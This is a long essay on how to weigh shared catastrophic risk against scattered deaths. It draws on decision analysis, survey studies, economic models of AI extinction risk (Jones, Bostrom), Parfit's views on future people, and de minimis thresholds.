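Rüger has a different objection to Frick's view. A villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them reinforced. You must choose whether he fires at the one ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 reinforced ones. Their glass would crack and disfigure the hostages inside, reducing each one's well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, you should save her under contractualism. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of escaping unharmed when the villain fires at the ordinary box, so each has an expected well-being of about 9.62. If he fires at the others, it is about 9.52. Frick's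 view now implies that you should let the villain kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

He thinks contractualists should judge by outcomes instead, in a suitably amended form. Scanlon originally did so, though he later changed his position and credited Frick. Under plan A, someone is sure to have a complaint as strong as death. Under plan B, there is an even chance that no one will, and if both people die, their complaints don't add up. So judging by outcomes seems to lead contractualists to prefer B. The result is more extreme when 8 billion people each face a one-in-a-million risk, because a scattered risk is practically certain to kill someone and a shared risk almost certainly won't kill anyone. A theory that never adds complaints can therefore imply that a chance of extinction is far less serious than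 a steady toll of scattered deaths.

Jussi Suikkanen has proposed that contractualists weigh both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. This would avoid some of the odd results about who knows what. But it would not by itself require a contractualist to count the second death in plan B, so it barely changes the comparison with extinction.

### Keeney's conflict between fair shares and avoiding catastrophe

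Regulators might hope to spread risks evenly and also avoid large accidents. The decision analyst Ralph Keeney showed that these aims can conflict in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Take two people with independent risks p₁ and p₂, and let u(0), u(1) and u(2) be the values that society gives to no deaths, one death and two deaths. The expected value is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)u(0) + [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]u(1) + p₁p₂u(2)

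Multiplying this out and collecting the terms gives

u(0) + (p₁ + p₂)[u(1) − u(0)] + p₁p₂[u(2) − 2u(1) + u(0)]

If the total risk p₁ + p₂ stays fixed and some of it moves from one person to the other, only the last term changes. The product p₁p₂ is largest when the two risks are equal. With a total of 10%, for example, the product is zero if one person bears all the risk and 0.25% if each person bears 5%. For a society that prefers the even split, the number in the last bracket must therefore be positive.

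The bracket is positive when u(0) + u(2) is greater than 2u(1), which is also the condition for preferring plan B to plan A. Catastrophe aversion requires a negative bracket. So anyone who wants independent risks shared evenly, and judges them only by the number of deaths, has to prefer plan B, the coin toss that may kill both people.

With the earlier scale of 0, −1 and −3, the bracket is −1. Splitting the risk evenly scores −0.1025 and putting the whole 10% on one person scores −0.1, so a catastrophe-averse planner would choose the uneven split.

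Keeney's result assumes that society values outcomes only by the number of deaths. Gajdos and colleagues describe later methods that score the fairness of individual risks separately from the death toll and then combine the scores. A regulator using one of these methods can consistently value both evenly shared risk and fewer catastrophes, but must still trade one against the other whenever the risks are independent. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, similarly studied six conditions for fairness between two people and worked out which of them a society can adopt together.

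### When the two people's fates are connected

Few large hazards strike people independently. If r is the correlation between the two deaths, Bernard and colleagues give the chance that both people die as

p₁p₂ + r√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

When two people's risks may not be independent, the chance that both die replaces p₁p₂ in the last term of Keeney's formula, and spreading the risk evenly no longer has to make a double death more likely. For example, if one person's risk is 50%, the other's is 25% and the risks are independent, the chance that both die is 12.5%. Evening out the risks gives each person a 37.5% risk. If the risks stay independent, the chance that both die rises to about 14%, as in Keeney's result. If the new arrangement ensures that the two never die together, that chance falls to zero. If it ensures that either both die or neither does, the chance rises to 37.5%.

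In this example the conflict disappears if the new correlation is below −1/15. More generally, Bernard and colleagues prove that with two people the conflict remains whenever the correlation stays the same or rises. With more people the result also holds if the transfer of risk leaves the other people's fates connected as before. If the transfer can change those connections freely, no general conclusion follows.

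When the risks are equal and perfectly correlated, the formula becomes

p² + p(1 − p) = p

so the chance that both die is p itself. At one in a million, independent risks give a one-in-a-trillion chance that both die, and perfect correlation makes that a million times larger. Moving from an uneven split, with two in a million on one person and nothing on the other, to an even split of independent risks only raises it from zero to one in a trillion. For risks as small as those that regulators usually deal with, how people's fates are connected therefore matters far more than how evenly the risk is spread.

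A hazard that kills everyone or no one spreads risk perfectly evenly. Bernard and colleagues show that, for given individual risks, the distribution of deaths is most catastrophic when people's fates are as dependent on each other as possible, as they are here. Because the risk is already even, a regulator can't make it fairer. It can only reduce the probability of the catastrophe or make people's fates less dependent on each other, for instance by making it more likely that some group would survive.

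### What people choose in surveys and experiments

Keeney's result quickly led to a test by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), reported in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*. They asked people to compare the certain death of one unidentified person in a group with an independent risk for everyone in it. In the version with 100 people, each faced a one in 100 risk, which gives about a 37% chance that nobody dies, a 37% chance of one death and a 26% chance of two or more. Of 118 participants, 100 approved of the certain death, the catastrophe-averse choice.

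When Keller and Sarin repeated the question a few years later, 42 of 53 people (79%) chose the gamble, whereas about 85% had chosen against it the first time. Samples this small could differ for many reasons, but such large majorities in opposite directions suggest that the answers don't come from a stable preference.

Keller and Sarin also asked about 100 islanders, each with a 15% chance of dying from a disease. The public health officer could give everyone a low dose of serum, cutting each person's risk to 10%, or give 50 of them a double dose, cutting their risk to 5% and leaving the other 50 at 15%. Expected deaths were ten either way. All but one of the 53 respondents chose equal doses. Rheinberger and Treich count this as evidence against catastrophe aversion, since equal doses make the number of deaths more variable.

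However, the standard deviation is 3 deaths with equal doses and about 2.96 with unequal ones, a difference too small for any participant to have noticed. Participants also said which option was fairer, and their answers matched their choices almost perfectly. The result is therefore poor evidence about how people regard large accidents, though it is good evidence that they want risk shared evenly.

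Questions that compare large and small accidents directly are more useful. Jones-Lee and Loomes asked 222 people in 1995 whether 25 to 30 deaths in one accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. 20% thought the single accident was worse, and 67% thought the separate accidents were. When participants had to spend a safety budget, 23% chose to reduce large accidents. In a Swedish study of traffic safety, members of the public also gave priority to preventing frequent accidents with one death over rare large ones. Among public administrators, about 40% favored each option and 20% were indifferent.

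*Experimental Evidence Against the Paradigm of Mortality Risk Aversion* (Rheinberger, 2010) reports two experiments involving between 1 and 100 possible deaths. In one, participants adjusted a number of deaths until two gambles seemed equally bad, and each answer was used in the next question. This measured how much worse each additional death seemed to them. In the other, participants chose between road safety options that differed in how often accidents happened and how many people each accident killed. Neither lay people nor hazard experts gave extra weight to large accidents.

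Rheinberger fitted a model to the road choices in which the badness of an accident with d deaths is d raised to some exponent. An exponent of 1 would mean that people simply count deaths, and a higher one would mean that they are averse to catastrophes. The estimated exponent was 0.84, which makes one accident with 100 deaths about as bad as 48 accidents with one death each. Some participants explained that they held the authorities responsible for a string of small accidents but saw a rare large one as bad luck.

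Rheinberger and Treich's review lists 19 results from studies like these. By their classification, 13 show people accepting the more catastrophic option, 3 show catastrophe aversion and 3 are mixed. The studies that found aversion were Hammerton and colleagues' study, a study of 22 senior French officials, many of them responsible for local safety, and a study of nuclear and fossil-fuel power that described accidents with thousands of deaths. Rheinberger and Treich suggest that people dread nuclear accidents because they have little control over them, whereas drivers feel they have some control on the road.

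Wording can change whether people prefer a certain number of deaths or a gamble. In a problem by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, a disease threatens 600 people. One programme leaves exactly 400 dead. The other has a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that all 600 do. When the question described the outcomes as deaths, 78% chose the gamble, but when it described the same outcomes as lives saved, 72% chose the certain result. James Druckman later mentioned both deaths and lives saved in the same question, and 43% chose the certain result.

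These studies all use hypothetical deaths, and most participants have never had to choose between policies that kill people. Experiments with real money give participants actual stakes, though the losses are less serious. In one, people would pay more to insure against losses that struck individuals separately than against losses that struck everyone together. That fits a preference for shared misfortune, perhaps because people dislike being the only one who loses.

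### From a few hundred deaths to 8 billion

Most of the studies in the review involve fewer than 1,000 deaths, and Rheinberger and Treich warn that they use "catastrophe" in a technical sense, not for an apocalyptic threat. To show how much depends on the step up from events of that size to everyone dying, the table uses some of the weightings above to compare a one-in-a-million yearly chance that all 8 billion people die with 8,000 scattered deaths a year. In the last two rows, each scattered death counts as a separate accident.

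| How society weighs deaths | How bad the shared risk is, compared with the scattered one |
|---|---|
| Every death counts the same | Equally bad |
| Bovens's function, applied to inequality between people | Half as bad |
| Bovens's function, applied to differences between outcomes | Twice as bad |
| Deaths to the power 0.84, as in Rheinberger's road choices | About one thirty-eighth as bad |
| Deaths squared, as on an F-N line with a slope of −2 | 8 billion times as bad |

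The last two rows differ by a factor of about 300 billion, although both weightings look reasonable for a road accident with three or four deaths. Fitting an exponent to choices about such accidents therefore can't show which row is right for 8 billion deaths. With an exponent of 0.84, a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would be only about as bad as 210 scattered deaths a year, because even a slight flattening of the curve has a large effect over billions of deaths.

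Psychologists' explanation for that flattening is also a reason not to rely on it. Fetherstonehaugh and colleagues found in 1997 that people became less sensitive to a given number of lives saved as the number of people at risk grew, and called this psychophysical numbing. If people give large accidents too little weight because they can't feel the difference between 100 deaths and 1,000, their answers reflect a limit of imagination, not a considered view that the extra 900 people matter less. The only result in the review that covers hundreds of millions of deaths, from Sunstein, also shows people accepting the more catastrophic risk, though Sunstein worried that people neglect harms with very low probabilities.

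A preference for spreading risk evenly gives no reason to accept a shared risk over independent ones, because both can give everyone the same chance of dying. The explanation that small accidents reveal negligence while large ones are bad luck depends on the hazard, and it would not excuse a developer who knowingly created a chance of killing everybody.

Even someone who considers only their own life might not see the two risks as equal. *Resource allocation, equity and public risk* compares people dying one at a time with everyone dying together, given equal yearly risks and equal expected deaths over a planning period. In its model, a person's choice depends on the length of the period, how they value earlier and later years, and how anxious each threat makes them. A visible yearly toll might cause more worry than a disaster that has never happened, which would make the scattered risk worse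 to live with.

The surveys also concern accidents that society would survive. Participants judging an Underground accident can assume that London will still be there the next day, with people to mourn the dead, run an inquiry and repair the line. To decide whether 30 deaths are worse together or apart, they need only consider the 30 and those close to them. Their answers don't show how they would compare 8,000 scattered deaths with a small chance that everyone would die.

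## What each person stands to lose and gain, and what is lost beyond that

For someone who cares only about staying alive, 8,000 scattered deaths a year and a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction are equally threatening. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show this with a simple model. If m is a person's yearly chance of dying alone and M is the yearly chance that humanity dies out, the person's chance of living through the next t years is

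(1 − m)ᵗ × (1 − M)ᵗ

Swapping the values of m and M doesn't change the result, so a purely selfish person has no reason to care which is larger. On this view, human extinction matters to each person only as their own death.

### Ten dollars each, or $80 billion a year

Economists put a price on small risks of death by looking at what people will pay to avoid them. If a million people would each pay $10 to remove a one-in-a-million risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This figure is called the value of a statistical life. According to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), US agencies routinely use a value of about $10 million or more.

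If everyone valued removing a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction at $10 a year, removing it would be worth $80 billion a year to the world's 8 billion people. In practice, people in poorer countries can't pay as much. Using one figure for everyone treats a life as worth the same everywhere.

The $80 billion figure helps rebut the claim that the risk is negligible, but like the expected death count it is based on, it doesn't reflect whether the deaths would happen together. Preventing 8,000 scattered deaths a year would have the same dollar value.

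An economist can also price the catastrophe directly. Rendall, who writes on population ethics, reports that the judge and legal scholar Richard Posner put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion in 2004 and called this very conservative. That is less than $100,000 for each person then alive. At that price, a one-in-a-million annual chance of extinction would be an expected loss of $600 million a year, about 1/130 of $80 billion.

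### What selfish people would spend on AI safety

Jones applies the same price to AI. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to an average American, more than a year's economic output per person. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3% and gave up nearly 4% of a year's output. He doubts that this was the best level of spending.

In Jones's model, AI poses a one-time 1% risk of killing everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's output would remove half of the removable part. People in the model value no lives but their own. Jones finds that they should still spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years, which would cut the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

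The assumptions are very uncertain, so he ran the model 10 million times with different values, letting the risk vary between 0% and 2%. Spending averaged 8.1% of output. It was zero in a third of the runs, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it.

Under Jones's main assumptions, a risk of 0.1% is too small to justify any spending on safety. A risk of one in a million a year adds up to 0.001% over ten years. Each American would still value removing that risk at about $100, but safety spending would have to be hundreds of times more effective than Jones assumes before selfish people would pay for it. A low individual risk can make prevention look like poor value even when the catastrophe would kill everyone.

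### How much risk faster growth is worth

People may also accept a risk for a large benefit. In an earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Jones asks how long people should run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

Running the AI for one more year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g in all later years. It also brings a chance δ of losing all those years. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. The gain is worth g, the expected loss is worth δ × v, and people should carry on as long as

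v < g ÷ δ

With growth (g) at 10% and risk (δ) at 1%, they should stop when v, the value of a year of life divided by average consumption, reaches 10. Population size cancels out because everyone shares both the growth and the risk. In the United States, v is now about 6, since a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

As people get richer, v rises because each extra dollar matters less to them while staying alive matters more. How fast it rises depends on γ, the number economists use to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. If γ is 1, well-being rises by the same amount each time consumption doubles, and v rises with the natural logarithm of consumption. Raising v from 6 to 10 then requires consumption to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one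 in three.

If γ is 2, well-being is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's American average counts as 1. Well-being is then 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. The value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than now. People should therefore stop after about four and a half years, having accepted a 4% chance of extinction, which is still twice the 2% that Aaronson would accept.

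A small change in the yearly risk, δ, also matters. If δ is 2%, g ÷ δ is 5, which is below today's 6, so people should not run the AI at all under either assumption.

Consumption in this model grows only while the AI runs. Houlden (2024) extends the model in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* to allow for growth without AI, and finds that this weakens the case for accepting high risks. Jones's second model includes 2% growth without AI and a single risk at launch. The table gives the highest risk worth taking in that model.

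| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited consumption at once | Unlimited consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ about 1) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If γ is 2, even unlimited wealth raises well-being only from 6 to 7, so people who expected no other growth would accept at most a one-in-seven risk to get it. Ordinary growth would bring part of that gain anyway, which halves the limit to about 7%.

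Longer lives change the answer much more. Halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and Jones points out that this gain and the risk of extinction can both be measured in years of life. People who cared only about their expected number of years would accept up to a 50% chance of extinction to get the longer life.

The argument depends mostly on that assumption. Bostrom (2026) acknowledges in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately.

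### Bostrom's surgery

Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on extinction risk, considers only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

He takes average remaining life expectancy to be 40 years. If medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching a superintelligence that kills everyone with probability x then lengthens the average life if

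(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be one in three.

Comparing an immediate launch with no launch leaves out the option of waiting while safety research reduces the danger. Bostrom therefore adds a yearly rate of safety progress, r, and a yearly death rate of 2.5% until launch. His formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk falls to

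(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the death rate before launch and m₁ is the rate afterwards, about 0.07%. If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the launch should go ahead at a risk of about 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes about nine years. Waiting one more year would then save about two people in 100 from the catastrophe, but about two in 100 who would have survived the launch would die of something else first. If research halved the risk every year, the threshold would fall to about 3%.

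Bostrom's later models discount future years and give less weight to each extra year of life, and both changes usually lengthen the wait he recommends. In many cases he recommends reaching the capability quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, because researchers learn most when they can study the finished system. He adds that a badly designed pause could do harm, for example by driving development into secret programmes, and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

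The models assume that researchers know roughly how dangerous a system is or can learn this from tests. Otherwise, nobody can tell when the risk has fallen to 19% or 3%. In *Full speed ahead*, a reply to Bostrom and another author, Häggström calls the case for racing ahead abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

### More risk than a limit would allow

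Jones's 1% a year is 100 times HSE's upper boundary for the public and 10,000 times the level it calls broadly acceptable. Bostrom's 19% would be far above both. Reasoning from each person's own interests can permit a much larger shared risk than individual limits would, even though both are worked out one person at a time.

The results differ because the models calculate which gamble a person would take for a large personal reward, while HSE's upper boundary limits the risk that others may impose on that person, almost regardless of the benefits. A patient's choice to have an operation with a 19% chance of death does not entitle a surgeon to operate on everyone else in town. Both models also assume that everyone shares the benefits. If the cures and the wealth reached only some people, the rest would face the same danger without benefiting.

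The acceptable risk also depends on age and health. If every year of life counts equally, someone with L years left who would gain G more years should accept a risk of up to G ÷ (L + G). This formula follows from Bostrom's rule and gives the figures below.

| Years left without superintelligence | Highest risk worth taking if success adds 20 years | Highest risk worth taking if success gives 1,400 years |
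|---|---|---|
| 60 | 25% | 96% |
| 40 | 33% | 97% |
| 10 | 67% | 99.3% |
| 1 | 95% | 99.9% |

In Jones's model, no single level of shared risk could suit everyone, because the risk a person should accept depends on how much they consume. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average should run the AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% chance of extinction, while someone who consumes twice the average should not run it at all.

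Old people often care about their grandchildren, who have more to lose from an early launch. Bostrom replies that young people also care about parents and grandparents who have little time left, and he expects the two concerns to roughly cancel out. That may be right for launch dates, but a grandparent can also want the family to continue after everyone now living has died. A model that counts only the years of people now alive leaves this out.

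### Children, culture and institutions

In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (2021), the physicist Damon Binder models the choice of whether to deploy AGI for humanity as a whole and finds, to his surprise, that accepting risks of a few percent could be rational. He adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger risks, so spreading safety techniques might not always make extinction less likely.

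Growiec and Prettner give one reason for the difference. Selfish people discount the future at a yearly rate of about m + M, since either kind of death would stop them from enjoying it. A family that cares about its descendants as much as itself discounts at about m + M − b, where b is the birth rate, because children replace the members who die. If births balance ordinary deaths, the family's rate is about M.

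Suppose ordinary deaths take 1% of people a year and the annual chance of extinction is one in a million. The extinction risk raises a selfish person's discount rate by a ten-thousandth of its value, but it makes up the whole rate for a family of constant size, because the family continues as long as its members don't all die at once.

They also find that, paradoxically, people who come to believe that extinction is more likely become more impatient and so less willing to invest in preventing it. This seems most likely to apply to a danger that continues every year whatever people spend. By contrast, in Jones's spending model, where money directly reduces a single risk, doubling the risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% of output to 23.2%.

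Institutions also depend on people dying at different times. A court or a university lasts for centuries because its older members train the people who replace them. If 8,000 people scattered around the world died each year, almost every institution would carry on, and so would every language with more than a handful of speakers. Extinction would end them all, along with all knowledge of what earlier generations did. Growiec and Prettner raise the possibility that the past is valuable only for what it offers people alive today, in which case losing it adds nothing to the harm of their deaths.

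Most people don't seem to share that doubt. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) surveyed people in the United States and China, and between 66% and 70% of each sample said that extinction within the next century would be bad. The American participants gave the most weight to the loss of all human progress and the failure of a duty to protect future generations, neither of which concerns anyone's own death, and to the pain of those who died.

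However, people did not rank extinction above everything else. The median American put its probability this century at 5% and said that it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In another experiment, some participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered the median probability of extinction they required from 20% to 9.5%, but it did not change how they ranked extinction against problems such as healthcare and education.

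### Peace, 99% dead and everyone dead

The philosopher Derek Parfit separated the loss of people now alive from the loss of the future. At the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would say the reverse.

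If we count only people now alive, the majority view is right. With 8 billion people, going from peace to 99% dead kills 7.92 billion, and going from there to extinction kills another 80 million. But 80 million survivors could have descendants for a very long time. If we count the 10¹⁷ future lives used in Kent's strictest limit, losing those descendants is more than 10 million times as bad as the 7.92 billion deaths.

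Individual risk limits and calculations based on the value of a statistical life treat the two wars almost identically. Both methods match the majority view in Parfit's comparison, whether or not the people who use them have thought about it.

### Whether people who never exist can lose anything

One objection is that people who are never born are not harmed. Parfit (2017), in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, discusses a principle on which one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. He imagines that everyone chooses a treatment that lets them live for a thousand years but leaves them unable to have children. Human history then ends, and on this principle nothing bad has happened. The principle still counts the deaths in a nuclear war as bad, since they are bad for the people killed, but it denies that the missing future makes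 the war worse.

Parfit replies with the case of a woman called Clare. If she conceives a child now, the child will have a disease that kills at 40. If she waits two months, she will have a different child who will live to 80. Most people think she should wait. Yet having the first child would be worse for nobody, because that child's life would be well worth living, and if Clare waited, that child would never exist. Anyone who thinks Clare should wait has to reject the principle.

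This is a good argument against the principle, but it doesn't prove that extinction deprives the world of something. Clare has one child whichever option she chooses, while extinction changes how many people ever live, and Parfit says that cases of that kind raise the hardest questions. Someone can agree that Clare should have the healthier child and still follow the philosopher Jan Narveson, who thought it good to make people happy but morally neutral to create happy people.

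Adding up the well-being of everyone who ever lives would make future lives decisive. But Parfit showed that this method also ranks an enormous population with lives barely worth living above 10 billion people with excellent lives, a result he called the Repugnant Conclusion. Using average well-being avoids that result. An early extinction would then be a loss only if later lives would have raised the average.

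Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes other reasons for dispute. Some philosophers give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and others think humans harm animals so much that early human extinction would be good on balance. But some think extinction might be terrible for reasons other than lost well-being, so the case for preventing it doesn't depend entirely on adding up possible lives.

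Counting future people does not always lead to more caution. When Jones gave the future more weight in his model with γ at 2, the acceptable risk in exchange for unlimited consumption fell from 7.1% to 3.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the same change raised the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because each later generation would benefit from longer lives.

In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think that governments should not base their policies on the argument from future generations, because it could require extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to prevent catastrophes. Jones's results support them, since he finds that the best level of spending is 15.8% of output even when he places no value on future generations. The level rises to 29.5% when he also values one future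 generation of the same size as the present one.

### What people say when the future is described to them

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's guess about what most people think. They changed his 99% death toll to 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% dead and everyone dead.

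The researchers also varied the description. Some participants read about zebras instead of people, and others about a catastrophe that sterilized people without killing them. One version added a reminder that survivors could recover and have a long future. Another added that any survivors' descendants would eventually live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. The table shows how many participants judged the final difference, between 80% and everyone, to be the greater difference.

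| Version | British public | American public | Oxford students | People who put reducing extinction risk first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility instead of death | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Parfit was right about most people. Schubert and colleagues conclude that participants think mainly of the victims and overlook the long-term consequences. The zebra result fits this conclusion, since people may care less about individual zebras and so pay more attention to the species. The sterility result is less secure because its difference from the plain question was not statistically significant in the American sample.

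The reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had not considered the future. It also pointed them towards one consideration, and even so, half of the British participants and most of the Americans did not change their minds. The version with a very good future tests something different, because participants are told that humanity will flourish, which nobody knows. But its results show that most people are willing to count lives that don't yet exist if they are sure those lives will be good.

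Under a risk limit of one in a million per person per year, a catastrophe that would kill 80% of people could have a yearly chance of up to 1.25 in a million, compared with one in a million for extinction. This small difference roughly matches most participants' answers to the plain question, but it is much too small for those who think that the loss of the future matters most.

Some catastrophes could take away that future without killing everyone. Greaves's examples include a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. If people permanently lost control to AI systems that left everyone alive, a fatality limit would not cover the loss.

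## Whether a one-in-a-million chance of everyone dying may be ignored

Someone can agree that extinction would be a terrible loss and still consider a one-in-a-million chance of it too small to think about. Regulators who ignore a hazard because its probability is so low are applying a de minimis rule, named after the Latin maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. Whether such a rule allows a shared risk depends on how the regulator words it.

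### What a de minimis rule tests

*Why De Minimis?*, by Adler, defines de minimis tests broadly. A decision procedure contains one if it requires the decision-maker to check whether an outcome's probability is below a low threshold, and the answer affects the choice in some way. An agency might permit every hazard below the threshold, skip the full cost-benefit analysis, or do the analysis but leave out the improbable outcome.

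An outcome can be anything that might happen, such as one person's death from cancer or a flood that overtops a city's levees. Formally, Adler treats an outcome as a set of possible histories of the universe, so "Matt gets cancer" stands for all the histories in which he gets cancer.

American agencies apply such tests to very different outcomes, and their thresholds also vary widely. For carcinogens, the outcome is usually the death of one highly exposed person, and the threshold is often one in a million over a lifetime. For floods, the Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold back the "100-year flood" and ignored anything larger, although a larger flood has a 1% chance of occurring each year. A family that lives behind such a levee for 70 years has about an even chance of experiencing a larger flood.

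The result also depends on the period the test covers and on whether it applies to the total probability or only to the part that a decision adds. A yearly risk exactly at the threshold adds up to about ten times the threshold over a decade. If the yearly chance of extinction from all causes is already one in 1,000, a company that raises it by one in 10 million passes a test on the increase but fails a test on the total.

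### How the choice of outcome changes the answer

Suppose again that each of 8 billion people has a one-in-a-million chance of dying from a hazard this year, so the expected number of deaths is 8,000. The table gives the probability of four outcomes that a regulator might test.

| Outcome | If the risk is scattered | If everyone shares it |
|---|---|---|
| A particular person dies | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
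| Someone in a particular town of 10,000 dies | about 1 in 100 | 1 in a million |
| Someone, somewhere, dies | practically certain | 1 in a million |
| More than 10,000 people die | practically zero | 1 in a million |

If the regulator ignores any outcome with a probability of one in a million or less and considers only the death of a particular person, it allows both hazards. If it considers whether anyone dies, it stops the scattered hazard, which is practically certain to kill somebody, but allows the one that might kill everybody. If it considers whether more than 10,000 people die, and lowers the threshold to one in 10 million, it allows the scattered hazard and stops the one that might kill everybody.

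A limit on the chance that anyone dies is far stricter for scattered hazards than for shared ones, even though "nobody will die" sounds like a good definition of safety. If the limit is one in a million per year, a scattered hazard among 8 billion people can pose an individual risk of only about one in 8 quadrillion per year, while a hazard that would kill everyone at once can pose an individual risk of one in a million. The shared hazard can therefore cause 8 billion times as many expected deaths.

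Each person's own danger is the same in both columns of the table, so it can't justify the difference. The evidence for a preference for shared deaths over scattered ones is far too weak for a regulator to use it to support a factor of 8 billion. Even extending Rheinberger's road choices to the whole population made the shared risk only about 38 times less bad.

### Reasons for ignoring small probabilities

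Officials can't consider every possible outcome. Adler points out that to choose perfectly, a decision-maker would need a probability for every possible history of the universe, and no human brain could store even one such history. Leaving out improbable outcomes simplifies the decision, and a quick check of individual risk can save an agency from fully studying every hazard.

Another reason for a threshold, given by defenders of the asteroid test, is that a rule against all risk would forbid every action. Adler doubts that a threshold is the right solution. He says his own driving has at least a one-in-a-million chance of killing both him and a pedestrian, so a one-in-a-million threshold could still forbid it. It makes more sense to allow a risk if its benefits are large enough, which doesn't require a threshold.

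Philosophers worry more about tiny chances of enormous prizes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli introduced the classic case in 1713. A player flips a coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars, where n is the number of flips. The average winnings are infinite (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …), yet few people would pay much to play.

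Bernoulli proposed treating very small probabilities as zero. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, defends this, arguing that people who always maximise expected value can end up poor and close to death for no good reason.

Other solutions have problems too, as Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. In their example, a dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and barely lowers the chance of winning it. After 50,000 swaps, the person has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of winning and dies that night.

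Beckstead and Thomas call it timid to refuse any of the swaps, because refusing gives up an enormous gain to avoid a tiny loss of probability, and reckless to accept them all. The only other option is to deny that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

The devil's offers depend on a prize that can grow without limit. If only people now alive count, a catastrophe can kill at most 8 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of that toll counts the same as 8,000 certain deaths, so a refusal to be reckless gives no reason to ignore it. The worry has more force if future lives count. With the 10¹⁷ future lives used in Kent's strictest limit, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 billion lives, about 12 times the world's population. Someone can reject that larger figure and still take the 8,000 deaths seriously.

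The proposed thresholds also vary enormously. Kosonen (2022) reports in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* that the French naturalist Buffon chose one in 10,000 because that was the chance of a 56-year-old man dying within a day, which reasonable people ignore. Condorcet chose one in 144,768 for a similar reason. Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction is negligible by Buffon's and Condorcet's standards, but it is 2 billion times Monton's threshold.

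Buffon's reason for ignoring a small risk doesn't apply to a risk that continues. A 56-year-old may ignore a one-in-10,000 chance of dying today, but the same chance every day adds up to about 3.6% in a year. If the chance of extinction were one in 10,000 every day, humanity would have about an even chance of lasting 19 years.

### Rules of thumb for fallible officials

Adler examines several kinds of moral theory and argues that a perfectly rational decision-maker would have no use for a threshold under any of them. For theories that judge policies by their consequences, the argument is short. Let O be some outcome, such as extinction, and P its probability under a given policy. The expected value of the policy is

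P × (average value if O happens) + (1 − P) × (average value if O doesn't happen)

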